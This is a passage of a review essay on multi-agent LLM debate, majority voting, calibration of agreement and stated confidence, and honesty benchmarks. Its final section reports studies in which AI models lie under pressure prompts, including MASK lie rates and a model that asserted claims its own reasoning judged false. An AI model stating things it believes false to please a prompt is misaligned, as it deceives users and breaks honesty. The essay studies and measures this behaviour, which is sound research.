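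These results are stronger evidence that debate seldom beats a vote than that it leaves average accuracy exactly unchanged. The average accuracy of individual agents was nearly flat over five rounds on several datasets, as expected of a martingale, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, Qwen was right 81.4% of the time when it worked alone and 54.0% in the first listed round of debate, so reading other agents' answers seems to have lowered its accuracy.

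Choi and colleagues then tried to make debate favour right answers. In one version, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority. In another, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, with average accuracy of up to 76.3% for Qwen, but neither reached the plain vote's 76.9%. A third version used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it, and averaged 82.9% after five rounds. Agents often gave right answers during the debates but did not reliably keep them.

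### A proof that debate can beat a vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, each response reflects an underlying interpretation of the task, or latent concept. An agent reads the other responses, works out which interpretation best explains them, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

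They assume that the right interpretation is the most likely to produce right answers and that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. They also assume that at least one first response fits the right interpretation better than any other. They argue that under these conditions, this response guides the other agents, accuracy rises in every round, and the debate ends up more accurate than a vote on the first answers.

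Unlike a vote count, the model accounts for how much evidence each response carries, which depends on its content. But the proof has two weak steps. One is that it shows only that a group with a good response does better than a group without one, which doesn't guarantee that the group improves from one round to the next. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a right and a wrong interpretation. It reads one response that is three times as likely under the right interpretation and four that are each three times as likely under the wrong one. The odds for the right interpretation become 3 to 81, so the agent's belief in it falls from 50% to 3.6%. Without the good response it would have fallen to 1.2%, so the response helped, but the agent still ended up much further from the truth than it started.

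The proof also underestimates the benefit of voting when agents err independently. It treats a vote's accuracy as the agents' average accuracy plus a small discrepancy that becomes negligible in large groups. For independent agents, that discrepancy is the whole benefit of voting. If seven agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their vote is right 87% of the time, and the advantage grows with more agents. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that debate beats a vote if it raises the agents' average accuracy by more than voting alone would have gained.

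The results are mixed but more favourable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. Seven copies of a model judged answers or claims and debated for up to ten rounds. The table shows debate's gain in accuracy over a vote, in percentage points, on four text datasets.

| Model | Sports claims | Response pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 |
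| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 |

Across all the datasets, including two with images, debate scored higher in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. Most differences were no larger than the reported margins of error, typically two to four points. However, Gemini improved on all six datasets, which would be unlikely if debate had no effect on its scores.

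Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories are compatible because they describe different conditions. Debate is neutral when agents are interchangeable and every answer has the same influence. It can correct errors when some responses are more informative and the agents give those responses more weight. The practical problem is to create the second set of conditions without an answer key.

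### Giving better answers more influence

One way is to have agents state their confidence, which can help if they are more confident when they are right and hurt if they are more confident when they are wrong. In the three-agent example, suppose each right answer adds 2 to its weight and each wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 0.67 to 0.74 in one round. If the weights are reversed, it falls to 0.59.

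*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves the favourable case in general and uses reinforcement learning to produce it. The training rewards agents for right answers and for confidence ratings that match their accuracy, so they learn to express confidence and to use other agents' ratings.

The same work also changes how a debate starts, by sampling ten answers and picking the five that differ most from each other instead of using the first five. This raised the chance of at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

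However, selecting the most varied answers can discard correct ones. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are right and the other four all differ from one another. A random selection of five would contain three right answers on average, while the most varied selection would contain one. Agents that only count answers would therefore do worse with the varied selection. The method also discards the original split, so the starting answers no longer show how strongly the model favoured each one.

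With both changes, debate beat a plain vote in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.1% for Qwen and from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama. The vote used the original models, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the debate. Models trained to combine answers without a reward for confidence are a better comparison. The confidence-trained models beat them in 15 of the 16 combinations, though often by less than a percentage point.

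Agents can also check the competing answers. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the evidence from these checks to the neutral model as extra weight on each answer. If belief in the right answer is 2/3 from counting alone, the evidence raises it only if more than two thirds of the extra weight goes to that answer. For an outvoted answer to win, the evidence must favour it by more than its deficit in the count.

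They also give an exact formula for debate's gain over a vote:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L.

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and R is the share of these that debate gets right. M is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of these that debate gets right. V is the share of questions on which the vote is right, and L is the share of these that debate gets wrong.

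Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions. On another 15%, some models give the right answer but are outvoted, and on the remaining 15%, no model gives it. If debate reaches the right answer on 40% of the outvoted questions and 5% of those where no model had it, but turns 5% of the vote's right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 3.25 percentage points. If it turns 10% of the vote's right answers wrong instead, accuracy falls by 0.25 points.

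Debate did not help Qwen2.5-3B in these tests, but it did help the newer Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over eight sets of questions was 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 samples. Most of this gain came from 60 questions on moral disputes, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points. This result is weak evidence that newer models are better at judging one another's arguments.

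Yoa and colleagues save computation by having agents debate only some questions. A lead agent answers alone and consults another agent only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest low confidence. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of a full debate, with close to the computation of a single agent. But the method can't catch confident mistakes, because those never trigger a consultation.

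### Majority pressure

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, November 2025) is a controlled study of how agents respond to right and wrong majorities. Teams of three or four agents were given logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Each team had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. The agents discussed one player at a time, then each decided whether to change its answer for that player.

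Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini-2.5-flash agents that began in it ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini agents 30.0%, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite agents, in one of the model's teams, only 3.6%.

These rates determine how much more likely a majority answer is to be right if an agent keeps it after discussion. Suppose majorities are right 70% of the time before the discussion, and agents that end up wrong have kept their original answer. If an agent behaves like Gemini-2.5-flash, a majority answer that it keeps is right about 78% of the time. If it behaves like Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the figure is still about 70%, so its continued support adds no evidence that the answer is right.

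Despite this pressure, debate improved accuracy on the puzzles. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The average agent's accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% with four players and from 22.7% to 44.9% with eight. This is the strongest result here in favour of debate, and it is hard to reconcile with a neutral process.

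Comparing the agents' final answers with their first ones doesn't show how much they learned from one another, because discussing each player in turn also gave them many more steps in which to reason. The initial vote was also a weak baseline, since it was correct on fewer puzzles than the average agent. GPT-5 broke ties in the final vote, which may have improved the group's result but can't explain why individual agents improved.

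Wu and colleagues found that debate rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest positive association with final accuracy. When agents followed arguments that another model had rated as sound, they were right more than 90% of the time. The benefit of debate therefore seems to depend on whether agents can evaluate an argument, which the weaker models often couldn't do.

Agreement was a poor indicator of whether this had happened. With other factors held constant, larger puzzles led to more agreement but lower accuracy. Teams that started without a clear majority agreed less during the debate but were more accurate at the end.

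### Stopping when the votes settle

Debates take a lot of compute, so researchers look for a point where further rounds are unnecessary. Hu and colleagues stop when the distribution of the number of correct judges per question settles. After each round, they fit a curve to this distribution and measure the largest gap between the new cumulative curve and the previous one. They stop once the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

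The rule usually stopped debates after four to seven rounds, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than after all ten. The rule needs an answer key, though, because it counts correct decisions. Researchers can use it to choose a number of rounds on questions with known answers, but users can't use it to check whether the votes on a new question have settled on the correct answer.

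On one dataset, the number of correct judges varied widely at first, but by the second round most groups had either all seven judges right or all seven wrong. Both outcomes were equally stable, and the votes alone would not show which groups were right.

Votes can also settle for reasons unrelated to the truth. The neutral model behaves like the urn described earlier, in which each draw matters less than the last. In the three-agent example, the weights total 33 after ten rounds, and the next three answers can't shift the belief by more than 0.08. The agents' beliefs would appear settled even if the early rounds had moved them toward a wrong answer.

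Requiring every agent to agree doesn't clearly improve accuracy. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares a majority rule with a unanimity rule for teams of three, five and seven agents. In one set of tests on four benchmarks, the two rules differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Waiting for the last dissenters to agree used more tokens.

### Consensus with one model and with several

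If all the agents use the same model and it makes the same mistake in every sample, they agree from the start and have nothing to debate. If their first answers differ, debate can hide the uncertainty that the split reveals. The main finding of *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which examines panels of judges that assess computer code, is that a single round of debate erases the disagreement that verification needs. The first answers are therefore worth keeping, because a unanimous result that began as a four-to-three split deserves less trust than one that was unanimous from the start.

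A stable consensus among copies of one model can still be better evidence of a correct answer than their first vote if the copies found and checked a decisive argument. The final count doesn't show whether they did, but researchers can test for this on similar questions with known answers by measuring how often the copies abandon a majority answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

Agreement between different models before any discussion is usually better evidence of a correct answer than agreement among copies of a similarly accurate model, because different models' errors are less alike. Much of that advantage is lost once the models have read one another's answers. A weak model that sides with a strong one may add no evidence, and two weak models can outvote a strong one that is right. In the logic puzzles, mixing models gave modest gains when the team included strong ones, but it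 couldn't make up for weak reasoning.

Disagreement between different models is also worth keeping. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Chuan He had three different models debate questions from six benchmarks. When they split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. Siding with the minority only when it was right would have raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* describes a small classifier trained on records of the debates to decide when to overturn the majority. The classifier was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority, and it improved accuracy on all six benchmarks. A language model given the same records and task recovered more right answers but overturned so many correct majorities that accuracy fell. The size of the majority was not among the ten most important of the classifier's 22 features. The agents' behavior during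 the debate was a better guide to whether the majority was right than the number of agents who agreed.

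## Which signal gives a usable probability?

Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, whether it comes from one sample, a vote or a debate. If checking an answer costs £1 and acting on a wrong one costs £20, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. A score that only ranks answers can't show which ones have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

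Agreement is a number between 0 and 1, so people often read it as a probability. The main alternative is stated confidence, the probability a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. This takes one short request, while measuring agreement requires generating several complete answers.

### Calibration error and resolution

The formula for ECE uses the bins described earlier. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, with an average score of conf_b, and a share acc_b of them are right, then

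ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|.

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

- **Reliability** is Σ (n_b / N)(conf_b − acc_b)². Despite its name, it measures calibration error, so lower is better.
- **Resolution** is Σ (n_b / N)(acc_b − a)², where a is the share of all answers that are right. It is high when some bins are much more accurate than others.
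- **Base-rate uncertainty** is a(1 − a). It is the same for every score on a given set of answers.

The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same score.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. One score gives every answer 0.6. Another score, agreement, is 0.95 for 70 of the answers and 0.5 for the other 30. If 56 of the 70 and 4 of the 30 are right, agreement overstates accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and 0.367 in the second. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.367, or about 0.215.

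| Measure | Always 0.6 | Agreement | Agreement after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.215 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish the 40 wrong answers from the right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this weakness. Agreement has a much worse ECE but a better Brier score, because it separates a group of answers that is 80% right from one that is 13% right.

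The last column replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.5 with 0.13, the accuracy observed in each group. Such recalibration can remove calibration error but can't add resolution, so it wouldn't improve the constant score. Recalibration also requires questions with known answers, and the correction may fail for a different model or type of question.

A score can also be well calibrated and have a high AUROC without depending on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions of varying difficulty and gave every answer to a question the same score, the chance of answering that question correctly. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It could help a user choose which questions to check, but not choose between two conflicting answers to the same question. The researchers then tested ten real methods, including stated confidence but not agreement,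 on 11 models. Most methods gave similar scores to rewordings of an answer, but they were also poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

### A comparison that favours agreement

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence and agreement on the same 842 questions about facts and mathematics. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, which answered only 28% of the questions correctly. They measured agreement across ten samples per question. For stated confidence, each model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities. They also tested a classifier trained on the models' internal activity.

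| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence but twice the resolution, and it had the best Brier score of the three signals. For comparison, giving every answer a score of 0.28 would result in a Brier score of 0.202.

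Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the average accuracy. After the researchers recalibrated it for each combination of model and question set, it never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations. Some of its resolution may come from differences in difficulty between the question sets.

The models' unadjusted statements of confidence were far less reasonable. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher. In a third format, the model could answer, gaining one point if right and losing two if wrong, or pass for zero. Answering gains points on average if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should answer. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of at least 90. Confidence in each format was only weakly related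 to confidence in the other two.

### A comparison that favours stated confidence

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with newer models in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer trivia questions and, in the same response, state how confident they were. They then drew three more answers per question and measured agreement as the share of these that matched the original.

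| Model | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated confidence | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated confidence | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence was better than agreement on every measure for both models. Sonnet 5's agreement was also worse than a constant score. The model was right 92% of the time, so giving every answer a score of 0.92 would produce a Brier score of 0.074, half that of its agreement.

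Repeated errors explain most of DeepSeek's result. For four of its nine errors, all three extra samples matched the original wrong answer. Those four errors had the highest possible agreement score, so they could at best tie with right answers. This limited the AUROC of agreement to about 0.78, close to the actual 0.765.

Only two of Sonnet 5's eight errors had unanimous support, and low agreement on right answers was a larger problem. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate, 0.08, to the ECE, so much of the ECE of 0.144 must come from right answers that the extra samples didn't match. The software that compared the answers may have caused some of these mismatches. It had initially marked three of Sonnet 5's right answers as wrong because of their wording, and the researchers corrected these by hand.

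All these figures are imprecise because there were only 99 questions and so few errors. Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they reworded the request without changing its meaning, the confidence stated for 4% to 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of metric explains only part of the conflict. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, stated confidence does better on ECE but agreement does better on the Brier score, so a reader who looked only at ECE would draw the wrong conclusion. In Meyer and colleagues' data, stated confidence does better on both.

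The models and questions differed much more. Ghosh and colleagues tested small models that were usually wrong and seldom stated a useful confidence. Meyer and colleagues tested strong models on easy questions, and the models repeated several of their few errors in every sample. The number of samples also matters, because agreement can take only four values with three samples but eleven with ten.

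In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) varied the number of samples. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. They also tried a combined score, the average of agreement and stated confidence. The table shows AUROC.

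| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Stated confidence was better on average than agreement when both used the same number of samples, but the gap was small by eight samples. Agreement from eight samples also beat stated confidence from one. This helps reconcile the results with those of Lyu and colleagues, who drew 40 samples and found that agreement had a better Brier score than GPT-4's stated confidence.

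The results also varied by subject. On AIME contest problems, agreement between two samples had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.672 for stated confidence. Agreement also did better on law questions.

A reasoning model may consider and discard several answers within one chain, so a second chain could add less information. In one model, Del and colleagues found that agreement between chains was a markedly weaker signal with extended reasoning than with brief reasoning, even at the same token budget.

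Del and colleagues' clearest finding is that stated confidence and agreement complement each other. In all three subject groups, a combined score from two samples had a higher AUROC than either score alone from eight samples. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar average, but they had too few errors to rule one out. AUROC also doesn't show whether the combined score is calibrated. Del and colleagues avoided ECE because models often state confidence on a distorted scale and agreement takes only a few values. A user would therefore still have to recalibrate the combined score before treating it as a probability.

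### When a base model's agreement should match its accuracy

These comparisons do not explain why agreement should equal accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They call a model semantically calibrated if agreement matches accuracy after answers are grouped by meaning.

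The argument depends on how pretraining measures error. Its loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3 on a group of questions, but its preferred answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

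If the model lowered the first probability to 0.6 and raised the other to 0.4, the loss would fall to 0.673. Training should therefore remove the mismatch if the model can learn this adjustment.

The full argument has three steps:

1. **Equivalence.** A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. **Training.** Pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn. This is an assumption, which earlier theoretical work partly supports.
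3. **Ease of learning.** The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it starts to write. It needs this information from the first word, because it has to change the probability of the whole answer one token at a time. The researchers prove a related but weaker claim.

The model only needs to predict accurately how often it would give an answer, for instance that about 70% of its answers to a question would be "Paris", whether or not that answer is correct.

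The argument also requires the questions to be similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Such misconceptions are a likely source of self-consistent errors. Even a well-calibrated model can make these errors, but only a small share of its unanimous answers would be wrong.

The experiments support the prediction. The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and drew 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, though they were less accurate.

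### What post-training and reasoning change

Most people use models that have had further training, which can break this match. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with the same loss as pretraining, so the argument still applies. Reinforcement learning rewards good responses, which can favour overconfidence. Suppose answer X is right on 60% of similar questions and Y on the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. If it gave X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, it would be rewarded on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gave X, it would be rewarded on 60%. Training therefore pushes agreement towards 100%, although accuracy can't rise above 60%.

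Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third was much less well calibrated after additional training with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. The other post-trained models they tested were typically overconfident. This fits Ding's finding that almost half of gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers to graduate-level science questions were wrong.

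Chain-of-thought reasoning can instead lead to underconfidence. The third step of the argument fails because a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often led the other answers by only a small margin. If the right answer appeared in 60% of the samples for every question, a majority vote would always be right, but the level of agreement would suggest a 40% chance of error.

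The researchers tested the explanation by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict a model's answer distribution from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, agreement among the model's answers was usually well calibrated.

Most current models have had post-training and reason before they answer, so we have little reason to expect their agreement to match their accuracy. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. The models with both post-training and chain-of-thought reasoning were underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on competition problems. A correction fitted to the school problems would therefore worsen the overconfidence on the competition problems.

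### Is a settled distribution a calibrated one?

When a model answers the same question many times in a row, the distribution of its answers can settle. Kim and colleagues also checked whether this settled distribution gave better probabilities than the distribution from an ordinary request.

The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B to write a list of 100 one-letter answers, each drawn from the model's own probabilities. They then averaged each option's share over several lists. In a second version, they first put five independently sampled answers, which they call seeds, in the prompt. The table shows ECE on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

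| Method | Exam questions | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Settled, no seeds | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Settled, five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |

Settling improved calibration on the exam questions but not on the other two sets. Without seeds, it also reduced accuracy from 78% to 50% on the commonsense questions. Adding seeds restored the accuracy, but the ECE on the commonsense questions was then nearly twice that of an ordinary request. Each set had only 100 to 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

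If the model's probabilities were an exact martingale from the first answer, the average settled probability would equal the starting one, so a model that started overconfident would on average end just as overconfident. Any improvement in the averaged distribution would have to come from the early drift or from the different prompt.

A single sequence would give a less accurate probability than the starting distribution. In the urn example, the share of white balls starts at 0.6 but can easily settle near 0.4 or 0.8. Suppose answers with a starting probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and the later changes have nothing to do with the truth. The starting probabilities would then have a Brier score of 0.240, and the probabilities from single settled sequences would have a worse score of about 0.262.

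Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early answers match their later ones. With this training and five seeds, Llama and another model, OLMo-3-7B, both had lower ECE than with an ordinary request on all three sets. However, OLMo's Brier score got slightly worse on two of the sets. The researchers conclude that internal consistency doesn't guarantee calibration.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

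Stated confidence may partly measure a model's commitment to its answer, not just the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave its rating.

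Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. In the four models that didn't reason at length, the probability of the answer token predicted both almost equally well. It also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

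Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it could predict whether a model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict that choice almost perfectly, but some confident answers will still be wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models that didn't reason at length, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

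The result is less certain for reasoning models. The gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations, but token probability is a poor measure of the evidence behind an answer that the model already reached during a long chain of thought. Stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of seven combinations.

The choice of whether to withhold an answer also seems to form early. In Gemma 4, a classifier trained on internal activity just after the answer, before the model was asked about withholding it, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activity in a direction specific to stated confidence, the model changed how often it withheld answers.

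If a model states high confidence and then stands by its answer, a user therefore shouldn't count these as two independent signs of correctness. Nobody challenged the answers in Kumaran's experiment, though, so it doesn't show how well stated confidence predicts resistance to an objection. Kumaran notes that stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and it did so very well on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions.

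A conversation can also change the calibration of these scores. Tran found that a single further message from the user lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence, raised the ECE of a score based on token probabilities, and left the ECE of P(True) about the same. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy didn't. In an overconfident model, such a fall could improve ECE without making the score better at identifying errors. P(True) was more informative when a user talked the model out of a right answer. It fell by 0.85 on average, so the model gave the new answer but rated it very unlikely to be true.

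### The missing test for stability

None of the stability studies discussed so far tests whether stability works as a probability, meaning whether answers that survive a later step 80% of the time are right 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues measured the calibration of a settled distribution, not of the chance that an answer survives. Iwase and colleagues measured how well prefix consistency ranks answers (AUROC typically around 0.7), but not its calibration.

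There is also no obvious reason for the two numbers to match. Pretraining rewards a base model for giving each answer the right probability, but that argument does not cover how often an answer should stay the same after a rewritten ending or an objection.

A user who knows the share of right first answers can still convert survival rates into probabilities, as with reflection and challenges. At GPT-OSS-120B's reproduction rates on science problems, a reproduced answer is right 66% of the time if 40% of first answers are right, but 43% of the time if 20% are. Prefix consistency would give the answer its maximum score of 1 in both cases.

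## Does either signal show honesty?

A calibrated score shows how likely an answer is to be right, but not whether the model believes it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Under this definition, a false statement that the speaker believes is an error, not a lie.

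Suppose a user repeatedly asks four models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. Each model gives the same answer every time, and its goal is to get the user to accept that answer.

| Model's belief | Answer in every sample | Correct? | Honest? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No | 1.00 |
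| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No | 1.00 |

The second model makes a self-consistent error and the third lies. The fourth tries to mislead the user but gives the right answer by accident. Agreement is the same for all four, and so is semantic entropy, which its developers never claimed could detect deception. Stability would also be the same if all four kept their answers when challenged.

### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

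To identify a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues use agreement among the model's answers to neutral questions about a fact. Most of the 1,500 examples in their benchmark, MASK, pair these questions with a "pressure prompt", a realistic request that gives the model a reason to say something false about the same fact.

One question, from the leaderboard page Scale Labs' *MASK*, is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The test has four steps:

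1. **Ask directly.** The researchers ask the neutral question three times. If the answers differ, they conclude that the model has no belief.
2. **Ask related questions.** If the model answers "no" all three times, they ask two related questions. If those answers are consistent with "no", they take "no" as the model's belief.
3. **Apply pressure.** They give the model the pressure prompt.
4. **Compare.** If the model now claims that the zoo has mammoths, it has lied. If it denies this, it is honest, and if it avoids the issue, it is evasive.

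The related questions apply only to yes-or-no facts, not numerical ones. A second language model extracts the claim from each response. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated results 86.4% of the time.

MASK treats a model's answer as its belief if the model answers neutral prompts consistently, and treats a different answer under pressure as a lie. In the challenge experiments, a model that changed its answer might have changed its belief rather than lied. Ren and colleagues try to rule this out in MASK by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

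### What the scores show

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. For most of these models, they also ran the pressure prompts ten times and counted the examples on which the model lied at least once. The table shows the results for four models as percentages of examples.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 |
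| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 |

In the remaining examples, the model was evasive or had no consistent belief. The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so these cases count in a model's favour, and a model can look honest because its neutral answers disagree. Llama 3.2 1B had the best score in the full results, 86.9%, but gave the fewest honest answers. Among its responses that were clearly honest or clearly lies, 49% were lies, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

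Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to score lower on honesty. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The correlation with honesty was weaker but still negative when the researchers excluded examples on which a model had no belief.

Some newer models score much higher. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking at 95.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.3% on a private set of 500 examples. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's charts, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b but about 45% for Code World Model.

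Honesty has not improved steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more often followed system prompts that steered it towards claims it had rejected, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its chain of thought identified the claims as false but described the requests as "low-harm".

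That reasoning is evidence of what the model believes, and it doesn't depend on repeated answers. It also shows why intent is hard to judge. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't check whether each response was meant to deceive. A model that takes a request to be a harmless exercise may contradict its belief without trying to deceive anyone.

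### How often a lie comes back

The ten runs give a rough idea of how repeatable lies are. If GPT-4o had an independent 44.5% chance of lying in every run of every example, it would have lied at least once on 99.7% of the examples. It lied at least once on only 63.0%, so its lies were concentrated on certain examples.

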